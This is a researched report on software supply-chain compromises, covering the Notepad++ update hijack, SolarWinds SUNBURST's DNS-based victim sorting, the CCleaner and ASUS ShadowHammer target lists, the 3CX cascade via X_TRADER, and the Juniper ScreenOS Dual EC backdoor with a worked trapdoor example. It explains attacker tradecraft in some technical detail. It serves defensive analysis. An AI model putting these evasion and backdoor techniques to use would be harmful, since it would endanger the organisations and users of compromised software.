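The attackers broke into the shared server that hosted the Notepad++ website. Hostinger (2026), which owns the server, says they searched specifically for the Notepad++ domain, and it found no evidence that they targeted other customers on the server. The attackers lost access on 2 September 2025, when routine maintenance updated the server's kernel and firmware, but they kept stolen credentials for an internal service that could still redirect update requests. Hostinger changed those credentials after noticing suspicious activity in December.

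The attackers evidently used the credentials. Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) records malicious updates in late July and early August. The updates resumed in mid-September, after the attackers had lost the server, and continued until the end of October. It is less clear when the whole compromise ended. In the developer's statement, reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), the investigators say the attack ended on 10 November, while the host says access remained possible until 2 December. The developer settled on June to 2 December, about six months.

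Only selected users received the malicious link. Encrypting the connection would not have helped, because the attackers controlled the real server's responses, according to AISLE's *The Notepad++ Supply Chain Breach*. Kaspersky saw attacks on about a dozen machines belonging to individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia, a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador and an IT provider in Vietnam. The true number is probably higher, since Kaspersky sees mainly its own customers. Palo Alto Networks later also found targets in the United States and Europe, in sectors including energy, manufacturing and cloud hosting, according to Help Net Security's *Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026).

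The fake updates installed tools for controlling the machine remotely. The attackers changed the files, servers and installation method about once a month, so a description of one attack was of limited help in recognising the next.

Security firms and independent researchers, not governments, have attributed the attack. The developer says several researchers think a Chinese state-sponsored group was probably responsible. Rapid7's *The Chrysalis Backdoor* (2026) names the group as Lotus Blossom, with moderate confidence. Its main evidence is that the attackers used a renamed Bitdefender program to load a malicious file, a technique Symantec had previously described. This is suggestive, but another group could have copied the published technique. Rapid7 also found the same cryptographic key in several of the attackers' tools, which links the tools to one another more than to Lotus Blossom.

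The developer fixed the client in stages. On 18 November 2025, the Notepad++ project warned of a potential hijacking flaw and told users to upgrade manually. In version 8.8.9, released on 9 December, the client checks the installer's signature and certificate and stops if either check fails. Later that month, the project stopped using its self-signed certificate and began logging failed checks. In version 8.9.2, which the developer announced in February 2026 under the name donho, the client also verifies a signature on the link file. ThaiCERT's *Notepad++ Enhances Update Security with “Double-Lock” Mechanism to Mitigate Supply Chain Threats* (2026) calls the installer and link file checks together a double lock.

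The additional check is useful because an attacker who controls the link could offer an old installer that has a known flaw but still carries a genuine signature. The fixes protect only users who install them, and the old client, which lacks them, has to fetch the new version. The developer therefore advised users to download the fixed version from the website themselves.

### What platforms changed, and what remains open

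Microsoft and the certificate authorities have stopped using MD5 for new signatures and have largely replaced SHA-1 with the stronger SHA-2 family. The replacement licensing certificates Microsoft issued in 2012 still used SHA-1, for which researchers produced a collision in 2017. Microsoft had limited the risk by issuing these certificates under a separate root that Windows does not trust and barring their use for signing code. Retiring a hash function only works if the owner finds every system that uses it. Flame's creators found a service that was still signing with MD5 after the industry had already rejected it.

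Since June 2023, industry rules have required private keys for new publicly trusted code-signing certificates to stay in certified hardware, which produces signatures without releasing the key. This makes it much harder to copy a key and use it elsewhere, as thieves did with Nvidia's. An intruder inside the vendor's network may still be able to send the hardware a malicious file to sign. If the intruder has compromised the build process, the vendor signs the malicious code itself, as happened with SolarWinds, CCleaner and ASUS Live Update.

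Some open-source projects also record their signatures in public logs. Sigstore, a free signing service, runs one that lets anyone look up what a given identity has signed. If an update client refuses files that are missing from the log, an attacker cannot secretly sign a special version for one victim, because the signature has to appear where the real developer can see it. The developer still has to check the log and recognise the entry as false, which is difficult after a build compromise because the malicious version's entry is one the developer expected to find. Windows does not require such a log entry before it runs a signed program, so most commercial desktop software lacks this protection.

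## How attackers pick a few targets out of thousands of infected customers

A spy who puts a backdoor into a widely used product gets access to far more organisations than he wants. Going further into any of them means logging in to machines, moving between them and copying data out, and any of those steps might set off an alarm that exposes the whole operation.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each victim he pursues has a chance p = 1% of exposing the operation, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of n victims exposes it is

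1 − (1 − p)^n

If each victim a spy pursues carries an independent 1% chance of exposing the operation, the total chance of exposure is about 10% for 10 victims and 63% for 100. Exposure would be practically certain if the spy pursued all 18,000 customers who downloaded the infected SolarWinds update. Another victim is worth pursuing only if the spy expects to gain more from it than 1% of what he would lose by being caught.

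In reality, the risk varies a lot between victims. If one of the ten were a security company with a 20% chance of noticing, the total risk would rise from 10% to 27%. The SolarWinds attackers took that kind of risk with FireEye, whose discovery of the intrusion ended the operation.

Attackers also risk discovery through the infections they ignore. If each idle backdoor had a one in 100,000 chance of being discovered, 18,000 of them would add a risk of about 16%. So attackers have a reason to switch off the backdoors they don't need, as well as to choose their targets carefully.

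### How SUNBURST's operators sorted their victims

SUNBURST, the backdoor that SUNSPOT inserted into Orion, encoded each victim's Windows domain name in its DNS lookups. It split long names across several lookups.

The attackers ran the DNS server that answered. A normal program connects to the address it gets back, but SUNBURST only checked which range the address fell into and treated that as an order. Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020), in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details*, list the ranges, which amount to three main instructions:

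- **Wait.** SUNBURST kept sending lookups. This was the default reply, according to Netresec's *Targeting Process for the SolarWinds Backdoor*, and meant that the attackers had not yet decided about the victim.
- **Stop.** SUNBURST changed a value in its settings file and never ran again. FireEye's kill switch worked by making the attackers' domain return an address in one of these ranges.
- **Contact a second server.** An address in one of three special ranges prepared SUNBURST to accept a different kind of DNS reply, a CNAME record, which gave the name of a command server. SUNBURST ignored a CNAME record that arrived without this preparation.

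The attackers could also return an active backdoor to its waiting state. Eckels and colleagues found that the attackers usually disabled the backdoors of organisations they did not want to target. The domain name alone was often enough to identify an organisation, and the attackers may already have had SolarWinds' customer list.

### What the SolarWinds counts measure

The figure of 18,000 is the number of customers who downloaded an infected update. The attackers never got usable access to some of them. The Internal Revenue Service's Orion server, for example, had no internet connection.

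On 17 February 2021 Anne Neuberger, the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber, gave a much smaller figure: nine federal agencies and about 100 companies "were compromised", as MeriTalk reported. *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021) describes these as organisations whose files and email the attackers could read.

Dividing one figure by the other gives about 0.6%, but some of the 100 companies may never have installed the infected Orion. MITRE records that the attackers also got in through accounts at cloud resellers and through certificates stolen from the email-security company Mimecast. The figure also leaves out people affected indirectly. According to Bing (2021), Neuberger said that several of the companies were technology firms that the attackers had breached to reach others.

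Outside researchers could identify only some of the targets. *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified* (Hjelmvik, 2021) used stored DNS records to find 23 organisations whose backdoors had been ordered to begin the next stage of the attack. Such records cover only part of the internet's traffic, so 23 is a minimum.

### CCleaner: a target list on the attackers' server

CCleaner is a popular program for removing unneeded files from PCs. In 2017 attackers got into the build server of its maker, Piriform, and 2.27 million users downloaded the infected version. *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018), by the security company Avast, dates the tampering to between 11 March and 4 July, shortly before Avast bought Piriform.

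The infected program sent the attackers' server details of each PC, including its name, network domain, installed software and running programs. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, obtained a copy of the server's files. A script in those files checked each PC against lists of domains, internet addresses and machine names. If it found a match, it sent the PC a second stage, further malicious code meant only for selected victims.

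The attackers could edit these lists at any time without changing CCleaner. Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* concludes that they added targets after seeing which organisations had connected. The lists named large technology companies, including Cisco. Dark Reading's *CCleaner Malware Targeted Tech Giants Cisco, Google, Microsoft* reports that Microsoft was also on them. The database also contained PCs at banks and government bodies, which the attackers could have targeted too. The software inventories probably helped them judge whether the next stage would run reliably and escape detection on a given machine.

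The estimated number of second-stage victims changed several times. Avast's *Update to the CCleaner 5.33.6162 Security Incident* said the company believed the second stage had never activated, based on data from the roughly 30% of CCleaner users who also ran its security software. Cisco Talos then found 20 deliveries in server logs covering four days and 700,000 connecting machines. Avast guessed from this short log that the total was probably in the hundreds. It later found a backup of the attackers' database going back to 18 August, with only a 40-hour gap. The backup showed that 1,646,536 PCs had contacted the server and 40 had received the second stage.

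Avast's first mistake shows how data from millions of home PCs can give false reassurance. If the 40 PCs had been chosen at random from CCleaner users, the chance that none of them ran Avast would have been 0.7^40, less than one in a million. Either the targets were unlike ordinary users, as PCs on corporate networks would be, or Avast's software failed to recognise the second stage.

The figure of 40 is a count of PCs, not companies, and a delivery doesn't prove that the attackers got any further into the network. Avast found ShadowPad, a remote-control toolkit that can record keystrokes, on four of Piriform's own computers. Avast thinks the attackers meant to use ShadowPad as a third stage against customers, but has not found it on any customer's PC.

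The attribution is tentative and comes from security companies. Avast thinks the Chinese hacking group Axiom was probably responsible, partly because of ShadowPad. Cisco Talos confirmed that some of the code matched a known group's malware but said this was not proof. The operators logged in to the server at times that fit an ordinary working day several time zones west of China, although Avast notes that people in different places may have shared the work.

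### ShadowHammer: a target list inside the malware

In 2018 attackers sent infected updates through ASUS Live Update, a program preinstalled on most ASUS computers. The updates had valid ASUS signatures and came from the company's own servers. Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019) dates the attack to between June and November of that year.

The attackers already knew which computers they wanted. The infected update contained a table of hashed MAC addresses, the numbers that identify network adapters. The update hashed the MAC addresses of the computer's own adapters and compared them with the table. If one matched, it contacted the attackers' server to download a second stage. If none matched, it wrote a small file containing a date and did nothing else.

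Kaspersky recovered more than 600 addresses from over 200 samples. The samples contained 14 different tables, each with between 8 and 307 entries, and some entries appeared in every table. The attackers also accounted for addresses that are not unique. One belonged to a virtual adapter and was the same for every user of a certain version of VMware, a program for running one computer inside another. For that address, the malware also required a match with the address of the computer's physical network card.

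A computer's MAC address normally isn't sent beyond its local network, so the attackers could not have collected the addresses by watching who visited a website. They must have had earlier access to the machines, their networks, or somebody else's records of them, but Kaspersky doesn't know which. CCleaner is one possible source, though this is speculation because nobody has publicly shown that the addresses came from it. Its infected version reported MAC addresses, which Avast used to count the PCs. Kaspersky also cautiously links ShadowHammer to BARIUM, Microsoft's name for the group behind ShadowPad.

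Because the target list was inside the malware, computers not on the list never contacted the attackers, so their owners had no strange traffic to notice. But anyone who obtained a sample also obtained its target list. Kaspersky cracked all the hashes it found and published a tool for people to check their own computers, although it could not identify most of the targets. The attackers behind SUNBURST and CCleaner kept their choices on their own servers, where they could change them, but every infected machine that reached those servers left network traffic that defenders might find.

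Other attackers have also been selective. Those who hijacked Notepad++ avoided a mass infection by sending the malicious link only to chosen users. The attackers who compromised the phone software 3CX pursued only a few of its customers.

Kaspersky found the infected ASUS code on the computers of more than 57,000 of its users and estimated that the total might exceed a million. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) gives a researchers' estimate of about 500,000. Kaspersky called it a mystery that the attackers had limited such a large operation to some 600 targets. The risk of discovery seems a sufficient explanation, because activity on the other computers would have endangered the attackers' access to the particular machines they wanted to reach.

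### What an infected customer can conclude

A company that finds SUNBURST on its Orion server, and no other sign of intrusion, cannot assume that the attackers had no interest in it. They may not have decided whether to go further. Or they may have broken in, obtained employees' logins and disabled the backdoor because they no longer needed it. Eckels and colleagues warn that the "disabled" setting is consistent with this second possibility, so it does not rule out a further intrusion.

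DNS logs give better evidence. An organisation that finds its own encoded domain name in them knows that the backdoor was present and that the attackers could have activated it. A CNAME reply is a much stronger sign that they did activate it. But an organisation that keeps its DNS logs for only a month or two could not have checked back to the spring, when the infected updates began.

Avast thought CCleaner users didn't need to restore their PCs to their state before the infection, while Cisco Talos advised restoring from backups or wiping them. Avast's advice was probably reasonable for home users, since only about one in 57,000 downloads led to a second stage, but it was dangerous for technology companies, because removing or updating CCleaner would have left the second stage in place.

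A company missing from the final target list on the CCleaner server could still have received the second-stage code. The two organisations with the most second-stage infections, whose domains belong to Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Japan's NEC, were not on the list when the server went offline. Avast thinks the attackers removed them after delivering the code.

Public victim counts can mislead a company by being too high or too low. The 18,000 figure includes thousands of organisations that the attackers never pursued. The count of about 100 companies leaves out any victim that had not found the intrusion by February 2021, as well as customers whose data the attackers may have reached through a breached technology firm.

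The attackers chose their targets deliberately, so a low average rate is a poor guide to a particular company's risk. Fewer than one in 100 Orion customers suffered a further break-in, but the odds were far worse for a government department or a security company. The script on the CCleaner server was set up to send the second stage to any connecting PC that belonged to a listed company. An AI developer with valuable model weights should expect to be on a similar list.

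Such a developer also cannot count on other customers to warn it, since most never receive the code that does the damage. Published lists of malicious servers may not help much either. The SolarWinds attackers used different servers for different victims, so DomainTools argues that only blocking known addresses would fail as a defence. To find out whether it was a target, the developer has to search its own network for stolen logins, unfamiliar remote connections and other signs of what the attackers did after the initial infection.

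## 3CX: one supplier's compromise leading to the next

In March 2023, 3CX, which makes telephone software for businesses, sent its customers infected versions of its desktop app. The security firm Mandiant investigated for 3CX and found that the attackers had got in through another company's infected trading program, X_TRADER, which a 3CX employee had installed on his own computer. According to Digital Watch's *Mandiant*, the firm called this a "cascading software supply chain compromise", in which attackers use one supplier's infected product to break into a second supplier and infect its product too.

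Mandiant had not seen one software supply-chain compromise lead to another before. There may have been earlier cases, such as the possible link between CCleaner and ASUS, but investigators traced most of the chain in the 3CX case.

### An infected installer for a retired product

Trading Technologies, a Chicago company, sold X_TRADER to banks and their clients for trading futures. Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks*, by the journalist Kim Zetter, reports that the company announced X_TRADER's withdrawal in September 2018 and withdrew it in April 2020. Attackers broke into the company's network in 2021, and that November they signed an infected installer with its certificate. The installer remained on the company's website until August 2022.

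Symantec's *X_Trader Supply Chain Attack Affects Critical Infrastructure Organizations in U.S. and Europe* describes what happened when someone ran the installer. It placed two malicious library files in a new folder, with a copy of a genuine Windows program to load them. It then started the real X_TRADER and deleted its own setup program. The libraries contained a backdoor called VEILEDSIGNAL, which could run its communications code inside Chrome, Firefox or Edge and contacted a page on Trading Technologies' website for instructions. To anyone watching the network, this traffic would have looked like a browser visiting the site of a company whose software the user had just installed.

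Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* raises the question of how anyone could compile and sign X_TRADER, a discontinued product, at Trading Technologies without the staff noticing. Symantec's analysis suggests that the attackers may not have needed to compile it. They could have packed a finished copy into their own installer, and would then have needed only the signing key or access to the signing system.

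In February 2022, Google's Threat Analysis Group discovered that North Korean hackers had planted hidden code on the Trading Technologies website to attack visitors' browsers. The group evidently didn't realise that the site was also offering an infected installer, which stayed up for another six months.

### From a home computer to the build servers

3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* says that the employee installed X_TRADER in 2022 and that VEILEDSIGNAL gave the attackers administrator-level control of his computer. Mandiant thinks they then stole his 3CX login from it. The earliest sign of them in the company's network came two days after they compromised his computer, when they used his login to connect through the VPN (virtual private network), the encrypted connection staff use to work remotely. Zero Day reports that the login also had administrator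 rights inside 3CX.

It isn't clear how long the attackers were in 3CX's network before customers received the infected app. Mandiant believed the employee had downloaded X_TRADER in April 2022, according to CyberScoop's *3CX supply chain attack was the result of a previous supply chain*, though the employee may have waited before running the installer. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025) dates the campaign's first sighting to November 2022. Depending on which date is closer to the first login, the attackers had between four and eleven months in the network.

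Once inside, the attackers collected more logins and used a free tool for relaying connections to move between machines. They renamed the tool to match the main program file of Microsoft's built-in antivirus. They eventually reached the servers where 3CX built the Windows and macOS versions of its app. On the Windows server they installed a program, TAXHAUL, which started with the operating system and ran with very high privileges. 3CX's *Initial Results from Mandiant Incident Response* explains that TAXHAUL decrypted its hidden code with a key unique to the infected machine, so an analyst who had only a copy of the files could not read the code. On the macOS server they installed a backdoor called POOLRAT.

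3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, first said that hackers had put the malicious code into one of the app's dependencies, which would have placed the original break-in outside his company. The security firm Volexity doubted this because both the Windows and Mac installers contained malicious code. It suggested that the attackers had spent time inside 3CX learning how the company produced its updates, and Mandiant's findings later supported this view.

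### What the customers received

*3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, a notice from the Irish government's National Cyber Security Centre, lists two infected Windows versions and four infected Mac versions of the 3CX app. 3CX had signed the app as usual. Apple had also notarised the Mac installer, which means it had checked the file for malware and found none.

The attackers also used a tool called SigFlip, which adds code to a signed Windows file without invalidating the signature. The signature is stored inside the file, so it can't cover every byte. The check has to skip the part that holds the signature, and SigFlip hides code there.

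On Windows, the infected app worked through several stages:

1. The app loaded an altered library file, which decrypted code hidden at the end of a second library.
2. That code waited before contacting anyone. Huntress, a security company, found a delay of seven days, while MITRE describes a random delay of one to four weeks.
3. It downloaded icon files from GitHub, the website where many programmers store their code. The icons contained the encrypted address of a command server.
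4. It contacted that server and downloaded a program that collected details of the computer and its browser history.
5. On a few machines, the attackers then installed Gopuram, a much more capable backdoor that could run commands, change files and load further modules.

The delay in the second step resembles SUNBURST's, but here it may have helped the customers. Huntress dates the first sightings of the malicious updates to 22 March. When security companies exposed the updates on 29 March, many infected machines had probably not yet contacted the attackers.

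3CX claimed to have more than 600,000 customers and 12 million users, in industries including aerospace and healthcare (Krebs on Security, 2023). These figures cover all of 3CX's customers and users, and nobody has published a count of the infected machines. Galea thought hundreds of thousands of customers had probably downloaded the update, but Mandiant could not give a number. Huntress counted 242,000 3CX phone management systems reachable from the internet, but that does not show how many people had installed the desktop app.

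Very few 3CX customers received Gopuram. *Not just an infostealer*, published on Kaspersky's Securelist, reports fewer than ten infected machines and says the attackers were particularly interested in cryptocurrency companies. MITRE adds the defence sector. If 100,000 customers downloaded the update and ten machines received Gopuram, the rate was one in 10,000 downloads, though Kaspersky could count only the machines it could see. The attackers were selective for much the same reasons as those behind the CCleaner and ASUS compromises. When Zero Day reported on the case in April 2023, there was no evidence that they had stolen any cryptocurrency.

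### Customers' security tools noticed first

On 22 March, a week before the public warnings, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether anyone else's antivirus software was flagging the update. Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* describes the thread. The customer's SentinelOne software had reported that the app was injecting code into other programs' memory and showing other signs of an attack. More customers reported the same alerts. Some assumed that a signed app from a known supplier must be safe and set their security tools to ignore it.

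3CX's support staff joined the thread on 28 March and told customers to contact SentinelOne. When a customer suggested that 3CX contact SentinelOne itself, the support representative replied that there were too many antivirus companies to call them all. SentinelOne's product had been blocking the infected app for about a week, according to TechTarget, so customers who made an exception for the app had switched off a working defence.

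In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, Galea admitted that the company had not taken the alerts very seriously, because antivirus products often flagged internet-calling apps by mistake. 3CX uploaded the app to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus engines. None of them flagged it, and 3CX "just left it at that".

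The VirusTotal check probably reassured 3CX more than it should have. SentinelOne had detected what the app did while running on customers' computers, and a scan of the file might not reproduce that behaviour. Galea's point about false alarms is reasonable, because a company that treated every antivirus alert as an attack would have little time for other work. But 3CX should have called SentinelOne about these alerts, because they were for specific, suspicious behaviour and came from several customers just after the same update.

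3CX later said that it had received reports from a third party on 29 March, the day CrowdStrike published its findings, and had investigated immediately. It did not mention that customers had already been reporting the problem for a week.

### How firmly investigators blame North Korea

Mandiant attributes the attack to a group it calls UNC4736 and has "high confidence" that the group is connected to North Korea. Digital Watch reports that Mandiant has only moderate confidence that the group is linked to AppleJeus, a long-running North Korean campaign to steal cryptocurrency.

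Other companies had reached similar conclusions before Mandiant published its full findings. CrowdStrike blamed a North Korean group it calls Labyrinth Chollima, because an encryption key and some servers matched those in a campaign from earlier that month. Kaspersky attributed the attack with medium to high confidence to Lazarus, the best-known name for North Korea's state hackers. In 2020, it had found Gopuram at a cryptocurrency company in Southeast Asia, on the same machines as a backdoor from the AppleJeus campaign. ESET found that the 3CX malware closely resembled a Linux program that Lazarus had hidden in fake job offers from the bank HSBC.

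Governments were slower than security companies to name an attacker. CISA's *Supply Chain Attack Against 3CXDesktopApp* (2023), an alert from 30 March, passed on the companies' reports without naming one. That November, the South Korean and British security agencies, NIS and NCSC, jointly warned about North Korea's use of the method in *DPRK state-linked cyber actors conduct software supply chain attacks*. Infosecurity Magazine's report on the warning gives 3CX as a recent example. The case against North Korea is strong because several companies reached the same conclusion from partly different evidence, but it rests mainly on their work and has less government backing than the attribution of SolarWinds.

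The attackers may have infected X_TRADER to rob its users and found the 3CX employee by chance, but nobody outside the group knows their original plan. Mandiant considers them financially motivated, and a program for professional traders would make more sense as a way to reach people with access to money than as a way to reach a telephone company.

### Trading Technologies' objection

Trading Technologies rejected the label "supply-chain attack". It said it had never supplied software to 3CX and had no business relationship with it. It had retired X_TRADER in April 2020 after warning clients for 18 months, and it said nobody had any reason to download the program in 2022. X_TRADER also required an account, and Trading Technologies said it had "no idea" why a 3CX employee would want the program.

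The 3CX break-in began with a supply-chain compromise of X_TRADER's users. The attackers had tampered with X_TRADER, a Trading Technologies product, and people who downloaded it from the company's own site got a backdoor with the company's signature on it. One of those users had administrator rights at 3CX. Trading Technologies was right that it was not 3CX's supplier, and from 3CX's side the break-in looked like an ordinary case of a stolen password.

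The argument about retirement is weaker. Trading Technologies first told reporters that it had stopped hosting X_TRADER after early 2020, then confirmed that the infected version had been on its site from November 2021 to August 2022. Both statements could be true if the attackers uploaded the file themselves, but that would mean the company failed to notice it for nine months. The company's certificate was valid until October 2022, and Trading Technologies had still not revoked it in April 2023. Retiring the product also made the investigation harder, because the company had turned off the servers that ran it.

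Trading Technologies eventually counted 97 people who had downloaded the infected installer. Symantec found it at four other organisations: one American and one European in the energy sector, and two in financial trading. The attackers needed only one user with the right login, so fewer than 100 downloads of X_TRADER, an obsolete program, were enough to give them a route to a supplier with 600,000 customers.

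### Why vetting suppliers would not have found the route

Large organisations often vet a supplier by sending it a security questionnaire. A 3CX customer might have asked which suppliers the company used, how it protected its build servers and what outside code its app contained. 3CX could have answered every question honestly without mentioning X_TRADER. It had not bought or approved the program, which was on a private computer that 3CX did not manage, and the 3CX app contained none of X_TRADER's code.

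A company with 100 software suppliers, each with 200 employees who can log in from home, is exposed to mistakes on 20,000 people's computers. If each supplier has 100 suppliers of its own, the company may also be exposed to up to 10,000 more suppliers, most of which it has never heard of. In 2026, attackers again used one compromise to carry out another, through tools that AI developers use.

A better questionnaire would have helped a little. A customer could have asked whether 3CX allowed staff to log in from their own computers, and whether an ordinary administrator's login could reach the build servers. If the VPN had accepted only computers that 3CX managed, a password stolen from the employee's home computer would not have been enough to get in. If the build servers had been properly separated from the rest of the network, the attackers would have needed another way to reach them. After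 the attack, 3CX announced a dedicated build environment and more monitoring. Even with a better questionnaire, a customer would have had to take 3CX's word for its answers and ask the same questions of every company 3CX relied on.

Investigators have traced the compromises back to Trading Technologies, but they have not publicly established how the attackers got into that company, so the chain may have started earlier.

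## Juniper: a changed constant that opened VPN traffic

At Juniper Networks, a Californian maker of network equipment, an intruder made customers' encrypted traffic readable by changing little more than one number, a constant in the software of its NetScreen firewalls. These firewalls also ran the VPNs that linked customers' offices and remote staff. The SolarWinds and 3CX attackers, by contrast, added working programs to those companies' products.

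Juniper's chief information officer disclosed the problem on 17 December 2015 in *Important Announcement about ScreenOS* (Worrall, 2015). A code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of Juniper's NetScreen devices. The code contained two backdoors. One, which Juniper had been shipping since 2012, let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic. The other let anyone with a certain password log in as an administrator.

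### Why a VPN needs unpredictable numbers

Two machines that open a VPN connection have to agree on a secret key while others may be listening. In the method called Diffie–Hellman key exchange, each machine picks a secret random number, computes a public value from it and sends only the public value. Each then combines its own secret number with the other's public value, and both get the same result, from which they derive the keys for the traffic. The machines also exchange nonces, random numbers that they use once and usually send unencrypted.

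A NetScreen device got both its nonces and its secret numbers from a random number generator, a program that computes a stream of random-looking numbers from a secret internal number called its state. Anyone who learns the state can compute every number that follows. An eavesdropper who could work out the state from a nonce could therefore calculate the device's next secret number and then the traffic keys, without breaking the encryption itself.

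### Dual EC and its hidden key

ScreenOS used a generator called Dual EC, which the National Security Agency (NSA) designed and NIST published as a standard in 2006. Dual EC works with points on an elliptic curve, each of which is a pair of numbers (x, y). A rule defines how to add two points, and sP means the sum of s copies of the point P. Computing sP is quick, but nobody has published a practical way to find s from P and sP on a curve of this kind.

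Dual EC has two fixed, public points, P and Q. If the current state is s, then

next state = x(sP)

output = x(sQ)

where x( ) means the first coordinate of a point. Now suppose someone knows a number d such that P = dQ. He sees the output, recovers the point sQ from it and multiplies by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The first coordinate of sP is the next state, so a single output lets the attacker predict everything the generator produces afterward. In practice, Dual EC drops 2 of the 32 bytes of each output, so he has to try 2^16 = 65,536 possibilities, which is little work for a computer.

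The same idea works with small numbers if we replace the multiplication of points with powers and take the remainder after dividing each result by 23. Suppose Q = 5 and d = 3, so that P = 5^3 = 10. If the state is s = 7, the output is 5^7 = 17 and the next state is 10^7 = 14. An attacker who sees 17 and knows d can compute the next state, 17^3 = 14, and then predict the next output, 5^14 = 13, without knowing s. This is only an analogy to the elliptic-curve case, because anyone can find d = 3 by trying a few powers, while the real curve has about 2^256 points, far too many to search this way.

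Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, made the attack widely known at a cryptography conference in 2007. They pointed out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* that the standard specified Q without explaining where it came from. They could not tell whether anybody knew the matching secret. By 2005, the cryptography company Certicom had understood the weakness and the NSA had been told of it, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. In September 2013 the New York Times, using documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the agency had designed the weakness on purpose. NIST then withdrew its recommendation.

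### How ScreenOS leaked what it should have hidden

In 2013, Juniper told customers that two features of ScreenOS kept them safe. ScreenOS used Juniper's own Q instead of the one in the standard. It also used Dual EC only to supply starting values for a second generator, X9.31, and the rest of the system used only X9.31's output. The second safeguard should have been enough by itself, because the attack requires raw Dual EC output.

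Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed the code from dozens of ScreenOS releases and found that in the default configuration X9.31 never ran:

1. When some part of ScreenOS needed random bytes, the main routine set a counter to 0 and called a second routine to give X9.31 new starting values.
2. The second routine filled a 32-byte storage area with Dual EC output, copied it into X9.31 and set the same counter to 32.
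3. The main routine then began a loop that was supposed to overwrite the storage area with X9.31 output, continuing for as long as the counter was below 32.
4. The counter already stood at 32, so the loop ended before it started. Whoever had asked for random bytes received the raw Dual EC output still in the storage area.

The earlier version, ScreenOS 6.1, did not have this fault. Its main routine had its own counter, and it gave X9.31 new starting values only once every 10,000 calls, from a different source. Juniper introduced Dual EC, the shared counter, the shared storage area and the continual restarting together in version 6.2, in October 2008.

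The same release lengthened the nonces from 20 bytes to 32. With a 20-byte nonce, an eavesdropper would have had to guess the 12 missing bytes of the Dual EC output, and 2^96 possibilities are too many to try. A 32-byte nonce revealed 30 bytes of one output, plus 2 bytes of the next to check guesses against. Checkoway and colleagues know of no cryptographic benefit from nonces longer than 20 bytes.

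An attacker can run Dual EC forward from a known state but not backward, so he needs a nonce that the device generated before the secret number he wants. ScreenOS 6.2 also began generating nonces in advance, and it filled its store of nonces before anything else, although the key exchange code alone suggests that the secret number came first. On a freshly started device with one VPN set up, the first connection used the generator's first value as its nonce and the fifth for its secret number. In many cases, an attacker therefore needed to record only one connection to recover its secret number.

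To test this, Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device, installed firmware containing a Q for which they knew d, and set up three kinds of VPN connection. They decrypted each using only the packets from that connection. Some other configurations would have resisted the attack. In the older version of the key-exchange protocol, a strong shared password kept the traffic secret even from someone who knew d, and a rarely discussed option encrypted the nonces. The newer version offered neither protection.

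ScreenOS had passed the US government's certification for cryptographic products with X9.31 as its generator, and the testing laboratory didn't notice that X9.31 was never used. Several experienced researchers who suspected a bug in the routine also missed the shared counter before one of them, Willem Pinckaers, spotted it.

### The replacement of Q in 2012

Sometime before August 2012, somebody changed the constant Q in Juniper's source code, along with the expected answer in a self-test that would otherwise have failed. Official releases contained the new Q until December 2015.

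In the small-number example, an intruder can create his own key without knowing that the old one is 3. He leaves P = 10 unchanged, picks d = 5 and calculates the matching Q, which is 20 because 20^5 = 10. From state 7, the generator now outputs 20^7 = 21. The intruder computes 21^5 = 14, the correct next state. Anyone still using the old key computes 21^3 = 15, which is wrong. Replacing Q therefore gives access to the new key holder and removes it from the old key holder, if there was one.

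Nobody could have detected this by testing the device, because the numbers it produced looked as random as before to anyone who did not know d. Researchers outside Juniper found the change only because the company released corrected firmware that they could compare with the old version. Within two days of the announcement, the software engineer Adam Langley described how they did it in ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015). One long number differed between the two versions, and it came directly after the standard constants of a well-known elliptic curve. An error message about a failed "EC PRNG" test suggested that the number belonged to an elliptic-curve random number generator.

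Juniper's first repair restored its original Q and left Dual EC and the faulty loop in place. The company committed to removing Dual EC only after the press had covered the researchers' results. For a while, customers who installed the patch had to trust, without evidence from Juniper, that nobody knew the secret matching the original Q.

When Juniper announced the two backdoors, it had no reports of anyone using either. That is weak reassurance for the VPN backdoor, because eavesdropping leaves no trace on the device. CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, warned in *TR-42* that anyone who had recorded VPN traffic before the patch could still decrypt it afterwards, and advised customers to change any passwords they had sent over the connection.

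### The login backdoor

The second backdoor, which was much simpler, was a fixed password in the code that handles remote logins. Anyone who entered it with any username, valid or not, got full control of the device. Rapid7's *CVE-2015-7755* (2015) explains that the password looked like the formatting codes used for debugging messages elsewhere in ScreenOS, so a programmer scanning the code would probably have missed it. The security company Fox-IT said it found the password within six hours of starting to examine the patch. At the time, about 26,000 NetScreen devices were accepting remote logins from the internet.

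On 2 October 2025, CISA added this flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2015-7755*. The password had been public for almost ten years by then, so we can't infer anything from the listing about the people who planted it.

### Who did what

The released firmware shows that ScreenOS could leak Dual EC output from 2008 onward, that someone replaced Q in 2012, and that someone added the password later. It does not show who was responsible. The information on that comes from Juniper's few statements and a larger amount of reporting based on anonymous sources.

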